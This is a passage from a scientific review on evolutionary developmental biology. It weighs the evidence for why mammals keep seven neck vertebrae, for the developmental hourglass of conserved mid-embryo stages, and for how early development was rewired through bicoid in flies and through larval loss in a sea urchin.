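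The cancer evidence has not held up well. *Vertebral variation, Hox genes, development, and cancer* (2006), a blog post otherwise friendly to the idea, called it "a collection of correlations". Varela-Lasheras and colleagues later cited a 120-fold increase in childhood cancer among people with cervical ribs. *Association of rib anomalies and childhood cancers* (Zierhut, Murati and colleagues, 2011) compared chest images of 455 young cancer patients in Minnesota with those of 1,133 children X-rayed for other reasons, such as possible pneumonia. Six of the patients (1.3%) and nine of the others (0.8%) had cervical ribs. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of having them were 1.6 times as high in the patients, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 4.8. This interval is compatible with no effect or a fairly large one, but hardly with a 120-fold increase.

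This result does not necessarily refute Galis's argument. Zierhut and colleagues excluded children with known genetic syndromes and used a strict definition of a cervical rib, which they think may explain why they found no association. They also included all kinds of cancer, while the argument mainly concerned embryonic cancers. When they counted every rib anomaly together, 6.8% of the patients and 4.5% of the others had one, a modest difference that disappeared when they left out children from other states.

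### The Amsterdam X-rays

Cancer was only one of the proposed side effects. Galis, Van Dooren and colleagues studied deaths before birth in *Extreme selection in humans against homeotic transformations of cervical vertebrae* (2006). A hospital in Amsterdam routinely X-rayed the fetuses and infants it received for autopsy, and the researchers examined all 598 cases from 1992 to 1999. At least two people judged each image without seeing the autopsy report. The researchers then compared the results with published surveys of adults.

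| Variation | Dead fetuses and infants | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Rib on the last neck vertebra | 54.8% | 1.1% |
| Stunted first chest rib | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Missing or stunted twelfth rib | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Rib below the chest | 1.3% | 8.8% |

To turn the first row into a death rate, they assumed that 15% of recognized pregnancies end in death before birth and that 1% of babies die in their first year. They also used the cautious end of each confidence interval, so that 50.5% of the dead and 2.0% of the adults have a cervical rib. Of 10,000 pregnancies, 1,500 end in death before birth, and about 758 of those fetuses have a cervical rib. Another 85 babies die in the first year, 43 of them with a rib. Of the 8,415 survivors, 168 have one. Of the 969 with a rib in total, 78% die before birth. By the age of one, 83% have died, compared with 9% of those without a rib.

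Changes at the lower end of the chest are much less often fatal. By the same calculation, at most 38% of fetuses with a missing or stunted twelfth rib die before birth. Selection against these changes is therefore weaker, and the number of chest vertebrae varies much more among mammal species than the number of neck vertebrae.

A cervical rib is unlikely to cause death. It can press on nerves and blood vessels that run to the arm, but these problems usually begin in adulthood. Galis and colleagues found that cervical ribs were more common in fetuses with serious malformations, reaching 63.6% in those whose malformations were both major and multiple. Missing or stunted twelfth ribs showed no such association. A larger follow-up, *Evo-Devo of the Human Vertebral Column*, found cervical ribs in 67% of more than 1,000 dead fetuses and infants. In about half of these cases, the boundary between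 the chest and the lower back had also shifted.

### Whether the ribs disappear

The death rate assumes that a fetus with a cervical rib either dies before birth or still has the rib as an adult. If many of these ribs merge into the vertebra as the child grows, some adults without cervical ribs once had them and are wrongly counted as deaths.

Galis and colleagues rejected this objection for several reasons. Ribs were as common in the infants as in the fetuses, nobody had documented traces of such a merger in normal adult vertebrae, and a survey of 25,949 healthy girls had found cervical ribs in 0.5%, about the same as in adults. However, *The Epidemiological, Morphological, and Clinical Aspects of the Cervical Ribs in Humans* reports that 43.1% of stillborn fetuses had the ribs, but only 11.8% of infants who were born alive and died within a year. Either the most badly affected fetuses die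 earlier, or some ribs disappear around birth.

More recent counts strengthen the objection. Schut (2025) used three-dimensional ultrasound to examine the fetuses of 1,138 women referred for advanced scans. *Anatomical predisposition and neurological vulnerability to brachial plexus birth injury* (Beaumont, Wiberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65% of these fetuses had structures at the seventh neck vertebra that looked like rudimentary ribs. It also cites a study that found cervical ribs in around 40% of electively aborted fetuses, even those without other abnormalities. The Amsterdam calculation implies a figure of about 10%.

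Deaths cannot account for the difference. If 4,000 of the 10,000 fetuses had ribs, and ribs were present in 54.8% of the 1,500 that died, then about 21% of fetuses with ribs would die before birth, against 11% of those without. The true figure could be higher, because an ultrasound echo or a speck of cartilage may not be equivalent to the bony rib that shows on an X-ray. The last row of the table is another reason for caution in comparing fetuses with adults. Taken literally, it would mean that ribs below the chest protect a fetus from dying, but Galis and colleagues suspect that these ribs turn to bone too late to show. The estimate of 78% is therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot.

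Their explanation doesn't require so high a figure, because a disadvantage of one or two percent would be enough to keep a trait constant in all but small populations. It does require evidence that embryos can produce other numbers of neck vertebrae. This is undisputed, since about one adult in a hundred has a cervical rib. The variation keeps arising but has not spread, which suggests that selection keeps the number at seven, rather than an inability to develop a different neck.

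### Side effect or symptom

A cervical rib and a malformed heart could occur together for two reasons. The mutation that moved the neck boundary may also have damaged the heart, as Galis proposed, or a general disturbance in the early embryo may have caused both.

Galis and colleagues tried to separate the two using the available genetic diagnoses. Cervical ribs were about as common in 24 cases of single-gene disorders (66.5%) as in 54 cases with whole chromosomes missing or extra (63.0%). They argued that when only one gene is faulty, it must cause both the rib and the other abnormalities. But their examples include cystic fibrosis and a kidney disease, neither of which is caused by a Hox gene. If so many unrelated faults accompany cervical ribs, the ribs look more like a general sign that something has gone wrong. They might even be common among all fetuses, as the ultrasound results suggest.

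A genetic study by Schut supports this. It found many large errors in the DNA of dead fetuses and newborns with abnormal vertebral patterns, but none of the rare deletions or duplications recurred or overlapped with genes thought to shape the vertebrae. Galis's own group now takes a similar view. Its study of woolly rhinoceroses, *High incidence of cervical ribs indicates vulnerable condition*, attributes the ribs to a disturbance of the early embryo that may be genetic or environmental.

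The environmental cases matter because selection can change a population only by removing inherited differences. If a mother's illness caused both the rib and the fatal malformation, the death removes no mutation for a different neck. Such cases still show that the early embryo is tightly connected, and a mutation acting at the same point would probably do similar damage. The number of neck vertebrae is set when the organs first appear, close to the phylotypic stage, when embryos of different species in a large animal group look most alike.

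Experiments on animal embryos give more direct evidence of the connections. Galis and colleagues cite studies in which researchers moved the tissue that forms somites to a different position along the body. This changed how the nervous tissue beside it developed, when certain migrating cells set off, and how the limbs grew. The results show that several structures depend on the early layout, though some mutations might still change the neck without disturbing them.

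### Sloths and manatees

Sloths and manatees are the only mammals that regularly have more or fewer than seven neck vertebrae. Two-toed sloths and manatees usually have six or fewer, and three-toed sloths have eight or nine. Varela-Lasheras, Galis and colleagues examined 30 sloth and 18 manatee skeletons, along with 63 from related animals that normally have seven. If side effects normally prevent change in the number, sloths and manatees should either lack those side effects or tolerate them.

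Many of the sloths and manatees had side effects similar to those in mice and people with abnormal numbers of neck vertebrae, such as fused vertebrae, misshapen ribs or holes in the breastbone. Among their relatives, six of 11 dugongs, two of 17 hyraxes and one of eight anteaters had an abnormal neck, and all nine also had other conspicuous abnormalities, including missing toes. The relatives with seven neck vertebrae had no conspicuous abnormalities, although two of the five dugongs with normal necks had tiny holes in their skulls.

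Varela-Lasheras and colleagues suggest that sloths and manatees survive these defects because they move little and have low metabolic rates. In people, a cervical rib causes the most trouble in athletes, so an inactive animal may hardly notice one. A low metabolic rate should also mean less DNA damage and so less cancer. They compare this to dog breeds with extra toes, which persist because human care protects the dogs from the harm that abnormal development usually causes. Skeletal defects were frequent in wild-caught animals, which supports the idea that they do little harm, but the study examined only bones and so could not test the explanation about cancer. The side effects may also be avoidable, since five of the 11 three-toed sloths had no recorded abnormality apart from their necks.

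Some biologists doubt that sloths are exceptions. Buchholtz and Stepien proposed that the first seven vertebrae of a sloth are still neck vertebrae and that only the rib cage has shifted. Varela-Lasheras and colleagues replied that the vertebrae have changed shape, and that the eighth vertebra of a three-toed sloth has the side openings typical of a neck vertebra. *Correlation between Hox code and vertebral morphology in the mouse* still places the end of the sloth neck after the seventh vertebra, while *Homeotic transformations reflect departure from the mammalian ‘rule of seven’ cervical vertebrae* supports a real change. If the end of the neck never moved, sloths are not evidence of what happens when selection relaxes, which leaves only manatees to support the argument.

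A rival explanation traces the number seven itself to the origin of the muscular diaphragm. The cells that form this muscle migrate from the neck region of the embryo, so a change in the neck might interfere with breathing. On this account too, the neck would be hard to change because something else depends on it, but the dependent structure would be more specific, namely the diaphragm.

### The three questions

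Experiments show that some later structures depend on earlier ones. Disabling Hox genes changes the vertebrae, and moving the tissue that forms somites changes nerves and limbs. The human evidence is correlational, and nearly all the mortality figures come from it.

These experiments indicate that the early layout of the body is entrenched. Very little depends on the number of neck vertebrae itself, apart from the arrangement of nearby nerves, vessels and muscles. Galis argues that the number has stayed at seven because mutations can rarely change it without disturbing a step that much else depends on. A trait can therefore be as stable as the step that produces it, even when little depends on the trait itself.

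The number of neck vertebrae has also changed less than the number of chest vertebrae, which the same family of genes controls. Galis and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, because the lower boundary of the chest forms later, when fewer processes interact. Varela-Lasheras and colleagues extend the argument to birds and reptiles, whose longer necks end at a boundary that also forms later. But they mention an old rule, which Darwin knew, that parts repeated many times tend to vary in number. Mammals have more vertebrae in the chest than in the neck, so both explanations predict that the number in the chest will vary more.

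Nobody has shown that changing the neck became more harmful as more features came to depend on it. The forerunners of mammals already had between five and eight neck vertebrae, so the narrow range is older than mammals. Galis left open whether the link between the neck and the other functions of Hox genes arose in mammals or is older and does no apparent harm in birds and reptiles. Sloths and manatees, if they are real exceptions, suggest only that an animal's way of life can make the side effects of changing the neck less harmful.

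## Which embryonic stages are most conserved

Because more of development usually depends on early steps than on late ones, related species should differ least in their earliest stages and increasingly as development goes on. Wimsatt and Schank present this pattern as a probabilistic version of von Baer's law, which Karl Ernst von Baer drew from his comparisons of vertebrate embryos in the 1820s.

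The earliest stages of development fit the prediction poorly. A fertilized egg first divides into many cells (cleavage). The cells then move and fold into two or three layers (gastrulation), and organs begin to form after that. Early embryologists largely overlooked how much cleavage and gastrulation vary, and Ernst Haeckel's widely copied drawing of vertebrate embryos omits these stages. A mouse egg divides completely, while in a zebrafish egg only a disc on top of the yolk divides. Galis (2023), in *Evolvability of body plans*, notes that jellyfish, corals and their relatives have seven types of gastrulation among them. Within each large group of animals, however, these different beginnings lead to similar embryos by the end of gastrulation.

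In 1983 the embryologist Klaus Sander named this period of greatest similarity the phylotypic stage. In vertebrates, biologists usually identify it with the pharyngula, an embryo that has a tail bud, blocks of muscle and a series of arches in the throat region. A zebrafish reaches it about 24 hours after fertilization. In insects, it is the stage when the future body is a segmented band of tissue. In the 1990s Denis Duboule and Rudolf Raff described the pattern as an hourglass, because embryos of different species differ more before and after this stage than during it.

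### Comparing embryos by their genes

It is hard to say whether two species differ more in egg size or in somite number. Zeng and Irie (2026), in *Internalized Evolutionary Inertia on Body Plan Evolution*, explain that this problem led anatomists to leave the earliest and latest stages out of their comparisons. Since 2010 most researchers have instead compared gene expression, which is how active each gene is at a given time, because they can measure the same gene at every stage and in every species that has it.

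Kalinka, Varga and colleagues (2010), in *Gene expression divergence recapitulates the developmental hourglass model*, measured the activity of 3,019 genes in the embryos of six fruit fly species, whose lineages separated up to 40 million years ago. They sampled every two-hour period of the first 16 hours and calculated how much each gene's activity differed between species. Gene activity was most similar across species at 8 to 10 hours, the phylotypic stage in insects. Most genes individually followed the hourglass pattern, but genes for immunity and stress responses did not.

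Kalinka and colleagues also tested whether random change could explain the pattern. At every stage, stabilizing selection, which removes departures from a best level of activity, fitted at least 80% of the genes better than random change did. Among genes with the same best level in all six species, this selection was strongest at the phylotypic stage.

Domazet-Lošo and Tautz, in *A phylogenetically based transcriptome age index mirrors ontogenetic divergence patterns*, took a different approach in the same year. They studied one species, the zebrafish, and asked how old its active genes were. Each gene received a rank according to how far back in evolution it first appeared, with the lowest rank for the oldest genes. The age index at stage s is the average rank, weighted by activity:

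TAI(s) = Σ (rank of gene i × activity of gene i at stage s) / Σ (activity of gene i at stage s)

A low index means that old genes dominate. The index was lowest in mid-development, so younger genes contributed more to the early and late stages.

As Zeng and Irie recount, Irie and Shigeru Kuratani compared gene expression in four vertebrates (mice, chickens, frogs and zebrafish) in 2011 and found it most alike in mid-development.

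### How firm the hourglass is

The zebrafish result depends on how the genes are weighted. In *The Hourglass and the Early Conservation Models*, Piasecka, Lichocki and colleagues (2013) pointed out that the activity measurements differed by up to five orders of magnitude, so a small number of very active genes determined the index. A gene with a signal of 10,000 counts a hundred times as much as a gene with a signal of 100, but only twice as much after taking logarithms, which is standard for such data. When Piasecka and colleagues took logarithms first, the hourglass disappeared and the oldest genes were most active early in development, as the cone model predicts.

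They then sorted 3,077 zebrafish genes into seven groups according to the stage at which each was most active. The DNA that regulates genes was most conserved for genes active in mid-development, which is an hourglass pattern. Genes active early were the least likely to have gained duplicates, which is a cone pattern. Genes dating back to the common ancestor of animals and fungi made up 36.7% of the gastrulation group, against 25.7% of all genes. Protein sequences were about equally conserved throughout embryonic development.

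Damatac, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *A cellular basis for the hourglass pattern in vertebrate embryogenesis*, applied both methods to single-cell measurements from mice and zebrafish. They found an hourglass with each method, but its narrowest point fell at different stages. Gene expression in the two species was most alike at the neurula, when the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord forms. The oldest genes dominated at the pharyngula, the next stage. Most cell lineages followed the hourglass pattern, but those leading to blood and liver did not.

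Damatac and colleagues also found that late stages differed more than early ones. Piasecka and colleagues had found the least conservation in late development or adulthood for every property they measured. The widening after the middle is therefore better supported than the narrowing before it. Wimsatt and Schank say that all sides of the debate accept entrenchment as an explanation for the widening.

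Some anatomists deny that the hourglass exists. In 1997, Michael Richardson and colleagues published a paper titled "There Is No Highly Conserved Embryonic Stage in the Vertebrates". Vertebrate embryos differ considerably at the supposed phylotypic stage, in developmental timing and in important structures. Most biologists now speak of a phylotypic period that spans several stages. According to Kalinka and colleagues, some comparisons of developmental timing in vertebrates suggest that species differ most in the middle. These results need not conflict with the expression data, since two embryos can use their genes in similar ways and still form a given organ at different times.

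A weakness of the expression studies is that most cover few species. Chan (2021) notes that researchers often tested the hourglass in only one or two species, and that the evolutionary distances between species varied greatly from study to study. Some expression studies did not find an hourglass.

Comparisons across phyla, the largest groups of animals, have given the reverse result. In 2016 Levin and colleagues compared one species from each of ten phyla and found that they differed most in mid-development. This could mean that each phylum has its own conserved middle stage. Critics objected that a single species cannot represent a phylum, and that comparing species in pairs ignores how they are related.

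Sea urchins and their relatives show an hourglass, but their most conserved stage falls during gastrulation, earlier than the theory predicts and before the adult's five-part body becomes visible. Biologists have also reported hourglasses in plants and fungi, and *A transcriptomic hourglass in brown algae* reports one in the seaweed *Fucus*, whose ancestors became multicellular independently of animals. Duboule linked the hourglass to how animals activate their Hox genes, but that cannot explain the pattern in seaweed. Either the hourglass has a more general cause, or different causes produce it in different groups.

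### Interaction or resistance to disturbance

Sander and Raff attributed the conservation of the middle stages to dense interaction between parts of the embryo. Before the organs begin to form, there are few separate parts to interact. Later there are many more interactions, but most take place inside a limb, a heart or some other fairly independent module. In the middle stages, signals pass between the beginnings of all the organs, so a small change in one place can cause damage almost anywhere. According to Galis, the embryo is not yet modular at this point because animal cells lose the ability to become any cell type early on. The body plan therefore has to form while the embryo is small, and an embryo of that size has too few interactions to divide into independent modules.

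On this account, the number of dependents peaks in mid-development. Wimsatt's general claim would still hold, because the stage with the most dependents would change least, but the assumption that earlier steps have more dependents would be wrong.

Canalization could also keep the middle stage of development constant. If the embryo corrects most disturbances at that stage, mutations will accumulate without changing its form, and selection will have little variation in form to remove. George von Dassow and Edwin Munro made this argument for insects in 1999, based on a computer model of the segment polarity network, a set of genes whose striped pattern of activity marks out the segments of the body. The model still produced the correct stripes despite large changes in the strengths of the interactions between genes.

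Galis, van Dooren and Metz (2002), in *Conservation of the Segmented Germband Stage*, compared what mutations at this stage should do under each of the two explanations, then examined known fruit fly mutants.

| Effect of a mutation | If dense interaction is the cause | If canalization is the cause | In fruit flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the embryo's form | visible | hidden | usually visible |
| Size of the direct effect | can be large | small | often severe |
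| With one faulty copy of the gene | harm possible | little or no harm | usually little, with exceptions |
| On other parts of the body | many | few | many |

Even mutations that only weakened a gene were often lethal. One weak mutation of the gene *wingless* left flies without wings or antennae and with half the thorax missing. For the gene *engrailed*, researchers combined 58 mutations in pairs, so that each fly carried two different faulty copies. Nearly all the combinations were lethal, and the rest had visible effects.

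Galis and colleagues concluded that side effects keep the stage constant. Their evidence is strong for flies, although the third row of the table is closer to what canalization predicts. They also thought canalization might operate slightly earlier, in the network that first sets up the stripes, and that this would allow the stages before it to evolve.

Experiments on vertebrates have given less consistent results. If the middle stage is the most interconnected, disturbances there should do the most damage. Consistent with this, Galis and Metz reviewed studies of rodents exposed to harmful substances in 2001 and found that embryos were more vulnerable during early organ formation than before or after it. But when Uchida and colleagues tested zebrafish, frogs and chickens with environmental stresses and mutations in 2018, they found that death rates were highest around gastrulation and that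 survival was relatively stable during the phylotypic period.

Zeng and Irie caution against drawing strong conclusions from these death rates. Uchida and colleagues applied each stress at a single, fairly severe level and did not test whether the survivors could reproduce. Damage may also appear long after its cause. Vertebrate embryos begin to activate their Hox genes during gastrulation, so a disturbance at that stage may disrupt a process that matters mainly in the phylotypic period. More generally, nobody has directly mapped the network of signals that Raff proposed.

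Better evidence for canalization comes from measuring how much variation arises. Uchida and colleagues compared sibling embryos from a highly inbred line of medaka, a small Japanese fish, raised under identical conditions. The siblings were almost genetically identical, but their gene expression still varied, and it varied least at the candidate phylotypic stages. Zalts and Yanai found a similar reduction in variation among lines of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* that had accumulated mutations without selection for useful ones.

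These experiments show that mid-development is less variable to begin with, but canalization alone is unlikely to preserve a stage for hundreds of millions of years. Hidden mutations keep accumulating and can change the body once the buffering fails, as the fruit fly experiments with Hsp90 showed. Zeng and Irie add that canalization may itself result from long selection for a constant middle stage.

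### Reused genes and weaker pressure to change

In *Constrained vertebrate evolution by pleiotropic genes* (2017), Hu, Uesaka and colleagues proposed a related cause of side effects, which is that some genes are active at many stages of development. They found that these genes made up a larger share of the active genes during the vertebrate phylotypic period than at other times, and that stages with more of them were more conserved. The single-cell study by Damatac and colleagues similarly found that in mice and zebrafish, genes active in many kinds of cell were most common at the pharyngula.

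A mutation in a gene that evolution has repeatedly reused can affect every stage at which the embryo uses it. This is the kind of dependence Wimsatt described, except that development depends on a gene rather than a stage. The evidence is indirect, because a gene can be active in many places without mattering in all of them, though Hu and colleagues found that the most widely used genes were more often essential for survival. But reuse also helps new traits evolve. For example, the flight membranes of bats and gliding mammals evolved partly through the reuse of existing developmental programs.

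The middle stages may also change little because changes to them bring little benefit. Eggs, larvae and especially adults have to cope with different surroundings and food supplies, while an embryo halfway through development faces fewer such demands. Kalinka and colleagues recount that Darwin explained von Baer's law in a similar way, expecting adults to differ most because selection has the most opportunities to act in adult life. On this view, early stages could change even if many later structures depend on them, provided that the advantage of a yolkier egg, for example, outweighed the risk.

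Liu and colleagues found some support for this in 2021. In two fruit fly species, the regulatory DNA active in mid-development was more conserved and had fewer signs of selection for new variants. But the roundworm lines also varied least in mid-development, even though they had evolved without selection for useful changes. Weaker pressure to change may contribute to the hourglass, but it cannot fully explain it.

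### Several routes to the same middle

Wimsatt and Schank accept that early stages vary but still hold that they are entrenched. They suspect that early steps are hard to change within any one lineage, and that interfering with them experimentally causes problems. But they also suspect that related lineages can reach a similar middle stage in many ways. The middle stage would then be canalized, because it turns out much the same whichever route leads to it.

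Fly segmentation shows how this could work. Wotton and colleagues describe a gene network whose final pattern is highly conserved among insects, although the signals the mother places in the egg evolve quickly. Changes in the strength of some interactions between genes can compensate for the altered signals. Biologists call this developmental system drift. It requires a process that compensates for upstream changes, and the developmental lock had no such process.

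As Wimsatt and Schank say, entrenchment alone does not produce an hourglass. Some early features have few dependents, but removing all of these from the graph still leaves a cone, only a less steep one. Later models produce an hourglass by adding assumptions. In *An explanatory evo-devo model for the developmental hourglass*, it emerges when the genes that control development have increasingly specific functions as development proceeds. In *Developmental hourglass* (2024), Kohsokabe and colleagues evolved simplified gene networks and linked the resulting hourglass to slowly changing controls that reduced early noise. Both models show that an hourglass can evolve in a network full of dependencies, but neither shows which mechanism real embryos use.

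The reply risks making the theory untestable. If a cone is evidence of entrenchment, and an hourglass is evidence of entrenchment plus canalization, then no comparison of stages between species can count against the theory. The two parts of the reply also conflict. If an embryo reached the same middle stage whatever happened earlier, its later features would not depend on the early steps, so those steps would not be entrenched.

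Both parts can be true if canalization has limits. The embryo would correct small differences in its early stages, but large ones would still kill it. Early development could then change gradually, with compensating changes, until two lineages reached the same middle stage through early stages that no longer had much in common. In the formula from the beginning of this report, p would be close to 1 for small changes and far lower for large ones.

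This form of the claim can be tested. Severe disturbances should be at least as harmful early as in the middle, which was true of the fish, frogs and chickens but not of the rodents. Small early differences should shrink by the middle, and the results from the inbred medaka are consistent with that. The flies that Kalinka and colleagues compared are harder for Wimsatt and Schank to explain. If early steps are hard to change within a lineage, these close relatives should have had very similar early stages, but those stages already differed more than the middle ones. The reply holds only if most of those differences in gene activity were too small to matter or the flies had compensated for them.

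A more direct test would be to move an early component from one species into another. If later development in each lineage has come to depend on that lineage's own early steps, the transplanted part should often fail, even though both species reach the same middle stage. It should work better when transferred with the parts that evolved alongside it, just as old amino acids in Hsp90 worked better when several were restored together. This would test whether later development depends on the early steps now. It is harder to establish whether changing those steps became more harmful as more came to depend on them, because the ancestors in which the middle stage first became fixed are extinct. The best remaining evidence comes from lineages that have replaced an early step fairly recently, including the flies that use bicoid and a sea urchin that no longer has a feeding larva.

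## Early development that was rewritten: bicoid in flies and a sea urchin without a feeding larva

The strictest claim of lock-in concerns small groups of genes. A gene regulatory network is a map of which genes switch others on or off. Most of its arrows start at genes for transcription factors, proteins that control other genes by binding to the DNA near them. Davidson and Erwin (2006) argue in *Gene Regulatory Networks and the Evolution of Animal Body Plans* that these networks contain small circuits, called kernels, that evolution has been unable to rewire since before the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. They think this is why animals have gained essentially no major new body parts at the phylum level since then.

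### Kernels and their critics

A kernel is a circuit of genes that marks out the region of the embryo where a particular body part will form. The circuit does nothing else in the animal, although its individual genes may have other uses. Each gene depends on the products of several others, an arrangement that Davidson and Erwin call recursive wiring.

Their best example comes from sea urchins and sea stars, whose last common ancestor lived about half a billion years ago. Both animals use the same circuit of six genes to specify the endoderm, the layer of cells that becomes the gut. Five of the six encode transcription factors, and one of these genes, *otx*, receives input from three of the five. Losing the activity of any gene in the circuit is catastrophic for the gut.

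Davidson and Erwin give two reasons why such a circuit resists change. The first is that its genes are wired in a loop. In a simple chain of genes, a fault in the last gene leaves the earlier ones working, but in a loop each gene affects the others, so a fault anywhere can stop the whole circuit. The second is that everything that later happens in the gut depends on the circuit. By contrast, genes at the edge of the network, such as those for digestive enzymes, control no other genes and change freely even between closely related species. Davidson and Erwin believe that kernels evolved in the ordinary way and became fixed only once they were specifying body parts. After that, they could not be rewired, "only built on to."

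The experiments support a weaker conclusion. Disabling a gene shows that the embryo needs it now, but not what would happen if evolution altered a single link in the circuit or added a second control before removing the first. Entrenchment also explains only the fragility that comes from the circuit's position, since recursive wiring would make a circuit fragile even if nothing had been built on it.

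Cary, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic comparison of sea urchin and sea star developmental gene regulatory networks*, mapped the sea star's network with the methods that others had used for the sea urchin's. They found several shared circuits, including one with four of the six gut genes. Some of the shared circuits act late in development, so acting early does not distinguish them from the rest of the network. One of these late circuits maintains the lining of the body cavity and closely resembles a circuit that specifies the eye in fruit flies. Davidson and Erwin had listed eye specification in arthropods as a likely kernel. If the two circuits have a common origin, the same wiring has been kept in different body parts, so one body part's dependence on it cannot fully explain why it has lasted.

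Cary and colleagues think the cause of the stability is unclear. Recursive wiring may preserve a circuit, or a circuit that lasts for some other reason may gradually gain feedback links. They also expect their sea star map to be biased towards genes already known from sea urchins, which would make the two networks look more alike than they are.

The conserved core may be smaller than the original kernel. *A Framework for the Establishment of a Cnidarian Gene Regulatory Network* reports that in a sea anemone, a much more distant relative, three of the five transcription factor genes are active at the right time and place to specify the gut layer, but the other two are not. A recent review, *From Genes to Gonads*, describes the loop formed by the same three genes as essentially unchanged across the classes of echinoderms, the phylum that includes sea urchins and sea stars. The circuit may have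 grown around this core, but activity in the right place does not prove that the sea anemone's genes regulate one another.

Upstream of the shared circuits, the two echinoderm networks differ considerably. In an early sea star embryo, the same cells activate two genes, *delta* and *hesC*. Delta protein on one cell makes its neighbours activate *hesC*, which shuts down their own *delta*. Neighbouring cells therefore become different, and two cell types end up interleaved. Sea urchins have an additional gene, *pmar1*, which arose by duplication. It shuts down *hesC* in a few small cells at one end of the embryo, called micromeres, so these cells make Delta, which directs the cells around them. The new gene acts near the top of the network and changed how a major signal works, yet both embryos end up with the same circuit for the lining of the body cavity.

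### How bicoid took over the head end

A fruit fly mother places RNA from the gene *bicoid* at the front end of each egg. The embryo translates it into Bicoid protein, which is most concentrated at the front and directly controls dozens of other genes. Few genes affect more of the body's later development, because an embryo without Bicoid forms no head or thorax and grows tail structures at the front instead.

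Most insects nevertheless lack *bicoid*. It arose more than 140 million years ago in one group of flies, the Cyclorrhapha. According to *Ancient mechanisms for the evolution of the bicoid homeodomain's function*, some beetles, wasps and midges use a similar network to lay out the body from head to tail, but other transcription factors control that network at the front of the embryo. Biologists have worked out how *bicoid* could have come to control an existing network.

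The evolution of *bicoid* began with the duplication of a Hox gene, Hox3, which in insects helps form the tissues surrounding the embryo. *Escaping Constraints to Innovate* explains that flies outside the Cyclorrhapha use their Hox3 genes both in the mother and in the embryo. After the duplication, one copy apparently specialized in the maternal role and became *bicoid*, while the other could continue helping to form the surrounding tissues.

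Bicoid then had to gain control of genes that were already regulated. In the wasp *Nasonia*, Orthodenticle, a protein the mother also supplies, does a similar job. Bicoid and Orthodenticle bind to similar DNA sequences, so Bicoid could have used existing switches. *Suboptimal Intermediates Underlie Evolution of the Bicoid Homeodomain* recounts this proposal and argues that Bicoid's DNA-binding region evolved through intermediate forms that worked less well. A population could more easily have tolerated these forms while an older control still set up the front of the embryo.

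An experiment supports the idea that older controls could do part of Bicoid's work. In *Bicoid-independent formation of thoracic segments in Drosophila*, Wimmer, Carleton and colleagues (2000) used Hunchback, a protein found in many more insects than Bicoid is. They recreated in fruit flies a proposed ancient arrangement in which Hunchback from the mother controls the embryo's own *hunchback* gene. The embryos then formed thoracic segments without Bicoid. This makes it plausible that Bicoid and the older controls shared control for a period, at least in the thorax.

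Once both controls worked, mutations could remove the older links without doing much harm. Wimsatt and Schank argue that this loss made the change irreversible. In the seven-node graph near the beginning of this report, C could serve as a backup for B. If C disappears, losing B stops D and everything after it, even though the number of nodes downstream of B hasn't changed. A part can therefore become more entrenched because its alternatives disappear, even if nothing new is built on it.

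Nobody has observed a fly halfway through this process, and according to *Twenty-seven ZAD-ZNF genes of Drosophila melanogaster*, it remains unclear how Bicoid acquired its many targets. It is also uncertain which gene did its job before it. In *Embryo polarity in moth flies and mosquitoes relies on distinct old genes*, Yoon, Klomp and colleagues (2019) suggest that early flies used a gene called *pangolin*, because crane flies, which branched off early, concentrate its RNA at the front of the egg.

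Yoon and colleagues also showed that flies have changed the gene in this position several times.

| Flies | Gene that sets the head end |
|---|---|
| Fruit flies and many other Cyclorrhapha | *bicoid* |
| The midge *Chironomus riparius* | *panish* |
| Moth flies | *odd-paired* |
| *Culex* and *Aedes* mosquitoes | *cucoid* |
| *Anopheles* mosquitoes | *pangolin* |

Moth flies made the change without duplicating a gene. In flies generally, the gene *odd-paired* helps divide the body into segments. Moth flies also make a second version of its RNA, which starts at a different point in the gene. The mother places this version at the front of the egg. When Yoon and colleagues blocked the mother's version in the moth fly *Clogmia*, the embryos developed a tail at each end. Blocking the embryo's own version disrupted the segments but left the head and tail in place. Injecting the mother's version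 into the rear of one-hour-old eggs produced embryos with two heads, but the same injection at four hours did not.

They then injected *odd-paired* RNA from fruit flies and from *Chironomus*, neither of which uses the gene to set the head end. After a small adjustment to help the moth fly cells translate it, this RNA also produced two-headed embryos. The protein therefore needed no essential change to take on its new role, as long as it was present at the front of the egg early enough.

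This is close to the transplant test proposed for the hourglass, and the foreign part worked. The later steps depend on a signal that distinguishes front from back, and several different proteins can provide one. The formula p<sup>n</sup> does not apply here, because a replacement that supplies the right signal works for many later steps at once. The gene that provides the signal can therefore change even though the signal itself is deeply entrenched. Some lineages within the Cyclorrhapha have even lost *bicoid*.

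### A sea urchin without a feeding larva

Many sea urchins begin life as a pluteus, a swimming larva with long arms and bands of beating hairs that collect food. The adult develops inside the larva, and most of the larval body disappears at metamorphosis. The Australian sea urchin *Heliocidaris tuberculata* develops this way. Its close relative *Heliocidaris erythrogramma* produces large eggs that contain enough food to sustain the larva until metamorphosis. This larva is a simple oval covered evenly with beating hairs, and it has no working gut. The two lineages separated only about four million years ago, and their adults remain very similar.

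Rudolf Raff, who studied these species for many years, presented the case in a 1989 talk that Wimsatt attended. The case seemed to contradict von Baer's law, because evolution had removed most of an early stage with little effect on the adult, and it helped prompt Wimsatt to look for mechanisms that lower entrenchment.

Raff's group also fertilized *H. erythrogramma* eggs with *H. tuberculata* sperm. As *Life cycle evolution* describes, the hybrids developed into feeding-type larvae with short arms and went through a normal metamorphosis. Genes from the father could thus restore much of a larval form that the mother's lineage had lost. The cross also shows that an *H. erythrogramma* egg can develop into an adult through either kind of larva. It is a less exact test than replacing one gene, because the sperm brought a complete set of genes that had evolved together.

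To find what had changed in the gene network, Israel, Martik and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative Developmental Transcriptomics Reveals Rewiring of a Highly Conserved Gene Regulatory Network*, measured gene activity during development in both species and in a more distant sea urchin with a feeding larva. Large changes in gene activity were more common in the lineage that lost the feeding larva than in those that kept it. This difference was greater among genes in the known regulatory network than among genes in general.

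*Single-Cell Transcriptomics Reveals Evolutionary Reconfiguration of Embryonic Cell Fate Specification* examined which cells had changed. In sea urchins with a feeding larva, the micromeres are the first cells to commit to a fate. They build the larval skeleton and send signals that direct their neighbours. In *H. erythrogramma*, different cells take on these two roles at different times, and most cell types commit to their fates later than in other sea urchins. Many links between genes appear to remain but act later, while some otherwise widespread links have probably disappeared. The study inferred these links from genes that were active together, so researchers still need to confirm them by disabling the genes.

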